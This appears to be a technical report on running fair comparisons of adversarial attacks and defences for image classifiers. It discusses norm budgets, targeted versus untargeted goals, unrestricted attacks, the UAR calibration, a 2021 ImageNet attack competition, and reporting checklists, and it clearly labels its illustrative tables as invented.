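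Showing that one model is weaker than another requires attacking both under the same threat model, with each attack adapted to its target. DEEPSEC instead averaged each defence's results over many attacks under different norms. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% on this scale would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L-infinity half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0, which counts the changed pixels, 5% of the time) and then a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, the average also wrongly ranked first a defence that stronger attacks had already found to be less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every norm. DEEPSEC's versions of several attacks and of PGD training also had errors, so averaging may not have been the only cause of this ranking.

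A defence is broken if an attack succeeds under the conditions in which the defence is claimed to work. For a certificate, one misclassified image inside the certified radius is enough. A measured robust accuracy of 60% already includes errors on 40% of the images, so an attacker has to push the accuracy well below 60% without leaving the permitted set. Some defences are claimed to provide more than robustness under one norm. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone proposing a general-purpose defence to also test it on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and a failure on those would count against the broader claim.

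A valid unrestricted success, in which people still see the original object, proves that the model makes mistakes outside the norm limit. A single image is enough, and the rate of valid successes gives a lower bound on the share of images that have such an error under that kind of change. Poursaeed and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 4,800 images from their generator-based attack, and the majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. Nearly all of the misclassifications of those images are therefore real mistakes, but they provide no evidence about changes inside the limit. Poursaeed and colleagues also write that it is hard to compare the strength of unrestricted attacks fairly.

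### An MNIST defence outside its limit

The best-documented example is the MNIST model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which was trained on PGD examples with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the paper's strongest white-box attack, so the reference error rate is 10.7%. Mądry and colleagues also set up a public challenge in which attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3.

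Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, deliberately ignored that rule. Their main attack, the elastic-net attack or EAD, looks for the change δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The L1 size, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Without this term, the formula is the Carlini-Wagner attack. Adding it favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many, nearly the opposite of what an L-infinity limit favours. The function f also has a confidence setting, κ. The attack keeps changing the image until the target class's score exceeds every other class's by κ. A larger κ makes the image more likely to fool a model the attacker hasn't seen, but requires a larger change.

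Sharma and Chen knew the defended model's design, but they made their adversarial images on three undefended networks of the same design and then tested them on the defended model. They used 1,000 random test digits, each with a random target. Every cell below gives the targeted result first and the untargeted result second. The sizes are averages over successful attacks only.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
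|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most successful budget | 68.5% / 99.9% | 188 / 271 | 8.9 / 13.3 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% / 4.9% | 34 / 23 | 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% / 99.1% | 117 / 79 | 8.0 / 5.6 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 70 | 34.8% / 99.0% | 170 / 119 | 10.9 / 8.1 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% / 39.9% | 26 / 19 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
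| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% / 94.5% | 50 / 34 | 5.2 / 4.2 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% / 99.6% | 93 / 58 | 7.7 / 5.8 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| EAD, κ = 70 | 67.2% / 99.8% | 149 / 91 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The targeted results fall on both sides of the 10.7% reference. The model would look almost invulnerable with the Carlini-Wagner attack's 1.1% printed beside that reference and defenceless with EAD's 98.5%, even though both attacks had the same goal, were run against the same model and had no norm limit. Raising κ from 10 to 50 was enough to move the Carlini-Wagner result from far below the reference to far above it. The goal also mattered a great deal. At κ = 70, the Carlini-Wagner attack caused some wrong answer on 99.0% of the digits but the chosen one on only 34.8%.

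Unlike the reference attack, these attacks did not have full access to the defended model. Mądry and colleagues also tried transfer attacks within the 0.3 limit, and the model got at most 4.6% of the digits wrong, including the 1.2% it misclassifies without an attack. EAD's much higher rate therefore comes mainly from larger changes. EAD's changes had a mean L-infinity size of 1.00, so it typically turned at least one pixel from black to white or the reverse.

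The number of valid successes is unknown, because Sharma and Chen judged the images from a few printed examples and asked nobody to label them, but the sizes of the changes give some indication. PGD's untargeted images are on average an L2 distance of 13.3 from their originals, and most digits are closer than that to a real digit of another class. PGD's budget of 0.8 would also let it turn every digit solid grey, so the 99.9% is almost no evidence about the model. Mądry and colleagues remark that changes with an L2 size of 4.5 could confuse even a person, which casts some doubt on the EAD results at κ = 50 and above. The most convincing evidence is the 39.9% at κ = 10, where the average L2 size is only 2.6 and most of the digits are probably still readable.

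These results don't contradict the original paper's claim about L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, but they do conflict with its L2 claim, which it would be fair to call broken. Mądry and colleagues had tested the model with PGD and reported that it also kept quite good accuracy under L2 changes of up to 4.5. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) later found that gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks work poorly on this model because its first layer has learned to ignore pixel values below certain thresholds, such as 0.3, and those pixels give the attacker no gradient to follow. Images made on undefended networks avoid that problem. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also found the model highly susceptible to L2 and L0 changes.

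Sharma and Chen also conclude that L-infinity alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. Their pictures support this, since EAD's images look much cleaner than PGD's at a similar L-infinity size. But a budget only has to preserve the label. Images that exceed the budget show that it excludes many changes people would also accept, but they can't show that it fails to preserve the label.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) makes a more serious criticism of the norm. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to black or white undoes most small changes. An ordinary network with this rounding step was about as robust under L-infinity as the Mądry model. Rotating a digit by 20° before the attack evaded the defence. A high L-infinity score on MNIST can therefore come from a trick that works only for that norm.

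Training against larger changes didn't help either. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model with budgets of 0.4 and above, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, roughly what a model gets by always answering with the same digit.

### Real attackers obey no norm

If real attackers ignore norms, insisting on matched limits may protect claims that don't matter in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the best case for this view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A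 malware author needs the program to work and doesn't care how much it differs from an earlier version.

They also tested the Mądry MNIST model, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. Their attack could change the background of a digit by any amount, but not the digit itself or the pixels close to it, and it reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model's weights or training data, and half the time it found an error within six attempts. The published accuracy of 89.3% was sound for L-infinity attacks, but it did not show how the model would perform against other kinds of attack, such as drawing a line on the image.

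Relevance and comparability are separate questions. A result is relevant if its threat model resembles the attackers somebody expects to face, and two results are comparable if they measure the same thing. Dropping the norm bound can make a result more relevant, but it doesn't make it comparable with a norm-bounded result, or even with another unrestricted one. For example, recolouring a photograph and drawing a line across it may be equally realistic attacks, but their success rates measure different things.

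Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what the attacker can do and to justify it with a real system. They also treat it as a warning sign if a defence seems more robust to a strictly more powerful attacker. That check makes sense only when the results are comparable, so they aren't asking for looser comparisons.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls norm-bounded attacks a "toy game" and says they don't model real security problems, but recommends them for basic research because the rules are clear and the game is hard to win. If the norm limit is small enough, researchers also don't need to check the true labels of the attack inputs, as they usually must for realistic attacks.

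Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too, so solving the easier problem of resisting small changes is a useful step. Their argument depends on whether the realistic attacker can make those changes. Someone who uploads an image file can, because they control the exact value of each pixel, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't, and a model's weakness to faint speckle may be of no use to them.

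The objection still holds for anyone choosing a model to use. A perfectly matched L-infinity table can rank two copyright filters correctly for L-infinity attacks but wrongly for cropped videos. Someone choosing between the filters needs a matched comparison that tests both on cropped videos.

The criticism also applies to papers that present a norm-bounded result as proof of practical security. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used much the same norm-bounded rules, and that those with a security motive seldom discussed a real attacker at length. If a paper claims that its defence makes a deployed system safe, a valid unrestricted attack that succeeds is evidence against that claim, even if the robust accuracy in the paper's table is correct.

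Such a defence can even make the simplest attack easier. An attacker not bound by a norm can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 model misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, compared with 4.8% for a normally trained network, so this attacker would need fewer than half as many images on average to find a mistake in the defended model.

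## How to run a fair comparison

A comparison must hold different things constant depending on the claim it is meant to support. The previous section described the conditions for comparing two attacks or two models. To support a claim that one training method beats another, a researcher must also use the same network design and training data for both models.

| Comparison | Keep the same | Allow to differ |
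|---|---|---|
| Two attacks | Model, images, goal, permitted set, access, counting rule, computing budget | The attack |
| Two models | Images, goal, permitted set, access, counting rule | The model, with the strongest available attack on each |
| Two defences | Everything for two models, plus network design, training data and training settings | The defence |

When comparing attacks, evaluators should give each one the same computing budget, because otherwise the slower attack gets more chances to find an error. To find out which model is weaker, they should test each model with the strongest attack anyone can find, even if that attack takes ten times as long on one of them.

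*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) follows the rules for comparing defences in its tests of more than twenty fast adversarial training methods. Every method uses the same network designs and training settings, and none may use extra or synthetic data. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader would be ineligible because it was trained on 300 million synthetic images. This restriction is sensible for a study of training methods, but someone who only wants the most robust model has no reason to exclude that one.

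The attacker's access to the model can change a ranking by itself. Dong and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 with several untargeted attacks. In the table, the white-box attack is closely related to PGD, and the query attack estimates gradients from the model's output probabilities. Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

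| Defence | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 79.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 66.7% |

The randomised defence is the best of the three under the query attack and by far the worst under the white-box attack. Dong and colleagues think its random predictions make the estimated gradients unreliable.

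### The four-cell design

To separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the size limit, a researcher can run attacks with each goal under each permitted set on the same model. This gives four success rates: U, T and F from the previous section, and a new one, G.

| Attacker's goal | Norm-bounded | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | U | G |
| One answer chosen in advance | T | F |

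The researcher uses the same images and the same number of attempts in every cell. They also draw one target class per image beforehand and use it for both T and F, since separate draws could make one easier than the other.

Each row is a goal and each column is a permitted set, so two cells that share a row or column differ in only one of these. A mixed table compares U with F, which differ in both goal and permitted set.

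The previous section's invented models B and C had no untargeted, unrestricted result. Suppose that G is 85% for B and 90% for C. The effects, in percentage points, are then:

| Model | Goal, norm-bounded (T − U) | Goal, unrestricted (F − G) | Limit, untargeted (G − U) | Limit, targeted (F − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −15 | −15 | +65 | +65 |
| C | −50 | −65 | +30 | +15 |

Removing the size limit adds 65 points to both the targeted and untargeted rates for model B. For model C, it adds 30 points to the untargeted rate but only 15 to the targeted one, so no single number describes the effect of the limit. Results for only three of the four combinations of limit and goal would not show this difference.

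Every cell in the comparison needs a strong attack, because a weak one can overestimate the change needed to fool a model. Brendel and colleagues' attack fooled the Mądry MNIST model with much smaller L2 changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

| Attack | Median L2 change, untargeted | Median L2 change, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.24 | 4.79 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.70 |

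For each attack, forcing a chosen answer takes a larger change than causing any error, as expected. But comparing the untargeted figure in the upper row with the targeted figure in the lower row would wrongly suggest that forcing a chosen answer takes only about half as large a change.

Both studies come close to the four-cell design, but neither has an unrestricted column. Brendel and colleagues crossed the two goals with four norms on six models, and Dong and colleagues crossed them with two norms and four levels of access on 16 models.

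All four cells of a four-cell table need the same denominator, so Dong and colleagues' definitions can't be copied into one unchanged. Those definitions divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, but targeted successes by the number of all images. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted and a targeted attack each succeed on 425 of those 850. The untargeted rate would be 50% and the targeted rate 42.5%, although both attacks succeeded equally often.

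Using the same images everywhere also makes the comparison more precise. Let n be the number of images, b the number on which only the unrestricted attack succeeds and c the number on which only the norm-bounded attack succeeds. The difference between the two rates is (b − c)/n, with an approximate 95% interval of

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the two untargeted attacks succeed on 45% and 40% of the same 1,000 images, with 90 images on which only the first succeeds and 40 on which only the second does. The difference is 5 points, give or take 2.2. If the same rates came from separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin would be 4.3 points. Readers can't calculate the narrower margin from a paper that reports only the two percentages, because they also need the counts of images on which only one attack succeeds.

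### When only a published figure exists

The model behind a reference result is often public, in which case it is best to rerun the reference attack on the images chosen for the new attack. The result should be close to the published figure. For a model with 73.71% robust accuracy, a random sample of 1,000 images should nearly always give between 71% and 76.5%. A result of 60% would more likely come from a mistake in loading the model or scaling the pixel values than be a real finding.

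A rerun matters most when the available model differs from the one in the paper. Zhang and colleagues cite a claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the multi-resolution defence, but the copy they trained scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, in line with the figures in the code's repository. The paper's higher numbers came from larger models and longer training, and its creators had not released those models. If Zhang and colleagues had measured the effect of their own attack from 72% instead of 61.8%, they would have credited it with about ten points that came from the change of model.

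If nobody outside the original team can run the model, its figure belongs in a separate panel with its conditions. Brendel and colleagues list earlier results in this way, apart from their own. Three of their entries are:

| Model | Limit on the change | Accuracy claimed | Best outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.71% |
| Adversarial Logit Pairing, small ImageNet pictures | L-infinity, 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
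| Defensive distillation, MNIST | L0, 112 pixels | 99.06% | 3.6% |

Printing the best outside evaluation next to the claim is good practice, since two of these three claims had failed under such evaluation. But the list omits the attacker's goal. Both figures for Adversarial Logit Pairing come from targeted attacks, so a reader could mistakenly compare them with an untargeted result.

### Curves over the budget

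A single budget can favour one model by chance, so Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against every budget. Because a fixed-budget attack doesn't give the smallest successful change, they use binary search to look for the smallest budget ε at which the attack succeeds on each image.

Under white-box attack, TRADES is more accurate than PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so the published ranking depends on the largest budget the researchers test. The reversal may have little practical importance, though, because a budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and some pictures may no longer show their original object after such a change.

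They also plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries at a fixed perturbation budget. If one defence falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100, both have the same worst-case accuracy, but the second takes ten times as many steps to break.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, object that readers have to compare such curves by eye, and that models with different accuracy on unaltered images start at different heights. They replace the curve with a score for attacks. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found, which gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the budget at which the best attack leaves no correct answers, and A the area under an accuracy curve up to ε₀. An attack's score is

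(ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20 steps of 1/255, so ρ · ε₀ is 18 steps. If the area is 6 for the best attack and 9 for the attack under test, the score is (18 − 9)/(18 − 6), or 75%. A score of 100% means only that no other tested attack did better on any image.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each one at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. They counted passes rather than steps because some attacks need two passes per step and others restart several times.

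The implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm with its original code but about 26% in another library, which by default started the attack five times instead of once and used up its passes. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% in a different library that used a different loss function. A table that gives only an attack's name therefore leaves out information needed to interpret its score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified implementations among the common faults of robustness tests, along with mismatched models and uneven computing budgets.

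*AttackBench* covers only one of the four cells, because all its attacks are untargeted and norm-bounded. Its curves are hard to extend to the unrestricted column because the attacks may not share a horizontal axis. Natural Color Fool's limit of 0.2, for example, isn't in the same units as ε. A researcher can still measure the pixel changes afterwards, but an L-infinity axis would misleadingly place a single bright dot far above a faint recolouring of the whole picture. Success could instead be plotted against the share of images that people still give the original label. That share means the same thing for every attack, but each point on the curve would need a study with human participants.

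### Calibrating different kinds of attack

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) puts different attacks on a common scale without a human study. It measures an attack's strength by how well a model can resist it after training against that same attack.

The benchmark has six attacks. One is limited by the L1 norm. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG changes the numbers the JPEG format uses to store it. Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor adds striped noise. Each attack has a setting for the size of the change, but the units are unrelated. Fog's setting runs into the thousands, while JPEG's is at most 2.

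The calibration uses 100 of the ImageNet classes and one network design, ResNet-50. For each attack, Kang and colleagues:

1. Train several models against the attack, doubling the size of the change from one model to the next.
2. Attack these models at each test size and record the best accuracy that any of them keeps. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
3. Set the smallest size at the point where the ATA is still within 3 points of the 87% accuracy of an ordinary model. The largest size is the point where the ATA first falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.
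4. List the sizes between these two points, doubling each time, and choose the six whose ATA values are closest to those of an L-infinity attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps of 1/255.

For Gabor, the range from 6.25 to 3,200 gave ten candidate values. The six that most closely matched L-infinity were 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Across these six, the ATA falls from 84.0% to 14.6%, compared with 84.6% to 12.9% for L-infinity.

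A new model M then gets a score for each attack A, called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A) = 100 · Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and both sums run over the six sizes. The overall score is the average UAR across the six attacks.

The example below uses real ATA values and an invented model that has the same accuracies against Fog as against the L-infinity attack.

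| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model's accuracy, either attack | 70 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 225 |
| ATA, L-infinity | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| ATA, Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |

The model scores 100 × 225/362.8, or 62, against L-infinity and 100 × 225/449.6, or 50, against Fog. Its Fog score is lower because a model trained against Fog can do much better than this one at the larger sizes.

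The calibrated scores expose a weakness that L-infinity tests miss. Budgets in the left-hand column are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | UAR against L-infinity | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against L-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

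Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 16 improves the model's results in an L-infinity test but worsens them against the other attacks. Training against L2 gives the best average of the four, even though it comes second under L-infinity.

The method assumes that adversarial training works about equally well against every attack. If training against Snow went badly, the ATA would be too low, and every model's Snow score would be too high. The method also assumes that attacks with similar ATAs are comparable in other respects, but a change that people hardly notice may be hard for a model to resist, or the reverse. The ATAs are also imperfectly matched. At the largest size, a trained model keeps 64.7% accuracy against Fog and 12.9% against L-infinity.

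An average over six sizes doesn't show at which sizes a model fails. Against L-infinity, a model that matched the ATA at the two smallest sizes and got everything wrong at the other four would still score 46. Images can also start to confuse people at the largest size, so some of the errors counted there may not be valid attack successes.

The scores from Kang and colleagues' benchmark can't replace a leaderboard figure either. The benchmark uses only 100 classes and only targeted attacks, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. It therefore covers the targeted row of the four-cell design, whereas RobustBench's figures are untargeted.

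Running every attack at several sizes takes a lot of compute. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed 18 attacks outside the usual norms but evaluated models on ImageNet with only eight of them, at three strengths each.

### The 2021 competition as a protocol

The ImageNet competition that Liu and colleagues won let contestants change images however they liked. It combined attack success and image quality in one score instead of matching the strength of different attacks.

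Chen and colleagues, who organised the competition, selected 15 images that the target models classified correctly from each of the thousand classes. They divided the 15,000 images equally among three rounds. The attacks were untargeted, and contestants had to make their images without access to the target models' internals. The organisers replaced the target models between the first two rounds, which made it less useful to tune an attack to one set of models. In the final, the organisers ran the contestants' programs themselves on images that nobody outside their team had seen.

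A program scored the first two rounds. If S is the success rate, D the Fréchet distance between the original and altered collections, and L the LPIPS distance between each altered image and its original, the score was

100 · S · √(1 − min(D, 200)/200) · √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

with L raised to 0.2 if it was smaller and lowered to 0.7 if it was larger. LPIPS compares two pictures by their features in a neural network. The organisers included it mainly to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which could have had a high success rate.

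Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of the images, with D = 50 and L = 0.3, and another succeeds on 75%, with D = 10 and L = 0.15. The first scores 69.7 and the second 73.1, so a modest gain in quality can make up for a success rate 15 percentage points lower.

People scored the final. Five of them compared each successful image with its original, and a majority had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Five also rated its quality on a five-point scale. The image earned a fifth of its average rating, or nothing if the meaning had changed, which made 5,000 the highest possible total. (The published scale runs from 1 for the best quality to 5 for the worst, but the formula rewards high ratings, so the organisers presumably reversed the numbers.)

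The table gives the five best teams. The average credit is out of 5 and covers all of a team's successful images, including those that earned no credit. Some figures are derived from the published totals.

| Place | Method | Success rate | Average credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L-infinity, smallest sufficient budget from 4/255 to 64/255 | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| 2 | Changes to the picture's wave patterns, mostly the fine ones | 92% | 2.30 | 2,114 |
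| 3 | Pixel changes with a penalty on LPIPS | – | – | 1,861 |
| 4 | L-infinity, 32/255 | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| 5 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 78% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

The first- and fifth-place teams fooled the model about equally often, but the winners scored over 400 points more because their average credit was higher. This was probably largely because they used a larger budget only on images that needed one. They raised each image's budget until a separate set of models gave the correct class a probability below 1%.

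These totals also bound the rate of valid successes. No image could earn more than one point, so the winners had at least 2,210 valid successes among the 5,000 images. Their valid success rate was between 44% and 78%, and the runner-up's was between 42% and 92%. The totals can't narrow these ranges, because one image that lost its label can lower a team's score as much as several images of poor quality.

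The rules favoured small changes, and three of the five best teams used an L-infinity budget. The fourth-placed team said it tried many methods and chose this budget because it gave a higher machine score. The third-placed team built LPIPS, one of the three parts of the machine score, into its attack. Teams earned nothing extra for making a model give a particular wrong answer.

Human judgment changed the order. In the second round, the team that finished second overall had a machine score of 57.3, well behind the 66.3 of the team that finished fourth. The final used different images, so comparing the two rounds isn't a perfect test of the machine score, but the result fits the weak agreement between automatic scores and people's ratings in *SCOOTER*.

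The competition did well to give all teams the same images, models and judges, and to require that their programs work on new pictures. It shows who can cause the most errors with the least damage to the images. But it can't establish whether a model has weaknesses that norm-bounded attacks miss, because the rules didn't require teams to look for them. To find out, an organiser would have to limit the entries to, for example, recolouring.

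### Checking the saved images

An evaluator can enforce a rule while an attack is running or afterwards discard the images that break it. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests models that assess financial risk, shows that this choice can greatly change the number of successes. An altered loan record must still be possible, and an attacker can change only some of its fields. On one loan dataset, letting the attack run freely and then discarding impossible records left 3.7 successes (presumably an average over several runs). The attack achieved 2,832.3 when it corrected the record as it ran and changed only the permitted fields.

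An image attack can also seem weak if it wasn't designed to preserve the original label and people discard every image that no longer matches it. A version designed to do so would succeed far more often. In a fair comparison, both attackers know the rules for what counts as a success before they design their attacks.

Somebody then has to check that the attacks obeyed them. After the error that let their attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceed its budget, Zhang and colleagues adopted a simple safeguard. The attack program saves its final images to disk, and a second, independent program loads them and tests them on the original defence. The second program should:

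- take the original images from the dataset, not from the attack's memory, and match each one to its altered version;
- measure the change in the stated norm;
- run the unmodified model and compare its answer with the correct class and, for a targeted attack, the target;
- count the successes by the stated rule.

This would have exposed the original error immediately, because the program would have found pixel changes far above 8/255. The files have to use a lossless format, since ordinary JPEG compression itself changes pixel values.

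An unrestricted attack's method often implies a rule that a program can check in place of a norm limit. For example, Natural Color Fool should recolour identical pixels identically, and cAdv should leave lightness unchanged. Small deviations may come from rounding, but a large one means that the attack has broken the rule.

Checking images instead of code also lets outsiders score attacks they didn't write. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, requires each attack to output 1,000 images altered within a given limit, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the attack's reported success count.

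A second program can confirm an attack's successes, but it can't show that the attack searched well. To check the search, Cinà and colleagues use the test described earlier, in which an attack with no size limit should always succeed. One library's version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm, although the attack had beaten nearly all its rivals in its creators' own tests. A table cell filled using that version would have reflected a problem in the software.

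### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a success rate:

- the exact model and its accuracy on unaltered images;
- the attacker's goal and, for targeted attacks, how the researchers chose the targets;
- the norm and budget, or the limits that replace them;
- the attacker's access, and any other models used to make the images;
- the attack's code version, loss function, steps and restarts;
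- the number of images and attempts, the denominator and the margin of error;
- the result of the label test, including a control with unaltered images;
- the typical size of the changes, especially if there was no limit;
- the saved images and the program that checked them.

The opening table of this report printed a real reference result above an invented success rate of 90%. A corrected version keeps the reference result in its own panel:

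| Reference result (real) | Attacker's goal | Limit on the change | Access | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench | Any wrong answer | L-infinity, 8/255 | White-box | 10,000 | 73.71% |

The new results go in a second panel. All of these figures are invented. They are for white-box attacks on the same model, with 1,000 test images, one random target per image and one attempt in each cell. Percentages are of all 1,000 images.

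| New results (invented) | Limit on the change | Attack reached its goal | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | L-infinity, 8/255 | 27% | 20% |
| One chosen answer | L-infinity, 8/255 | 6% | 4% |
| Any wrong answer | Recolouring only | 97% | 58% |
| One chosen answer | Recolouring only | 90% | 52% |

The top row agrees with the reference result, which suggests that the researchers loaded the right model and attacked it properly. The 90% from the opening table appears again, but only 52% of the images are valid successes. Switching from small changes to recolouring raises the valid success rate by 38 points if any wrong answer counts and by 48 points if the attacker needs a particular one. Requiring a particular answer lowers that rate by 16 points for the norm-bounded attacker and by only 6 for the recolouring attacker.
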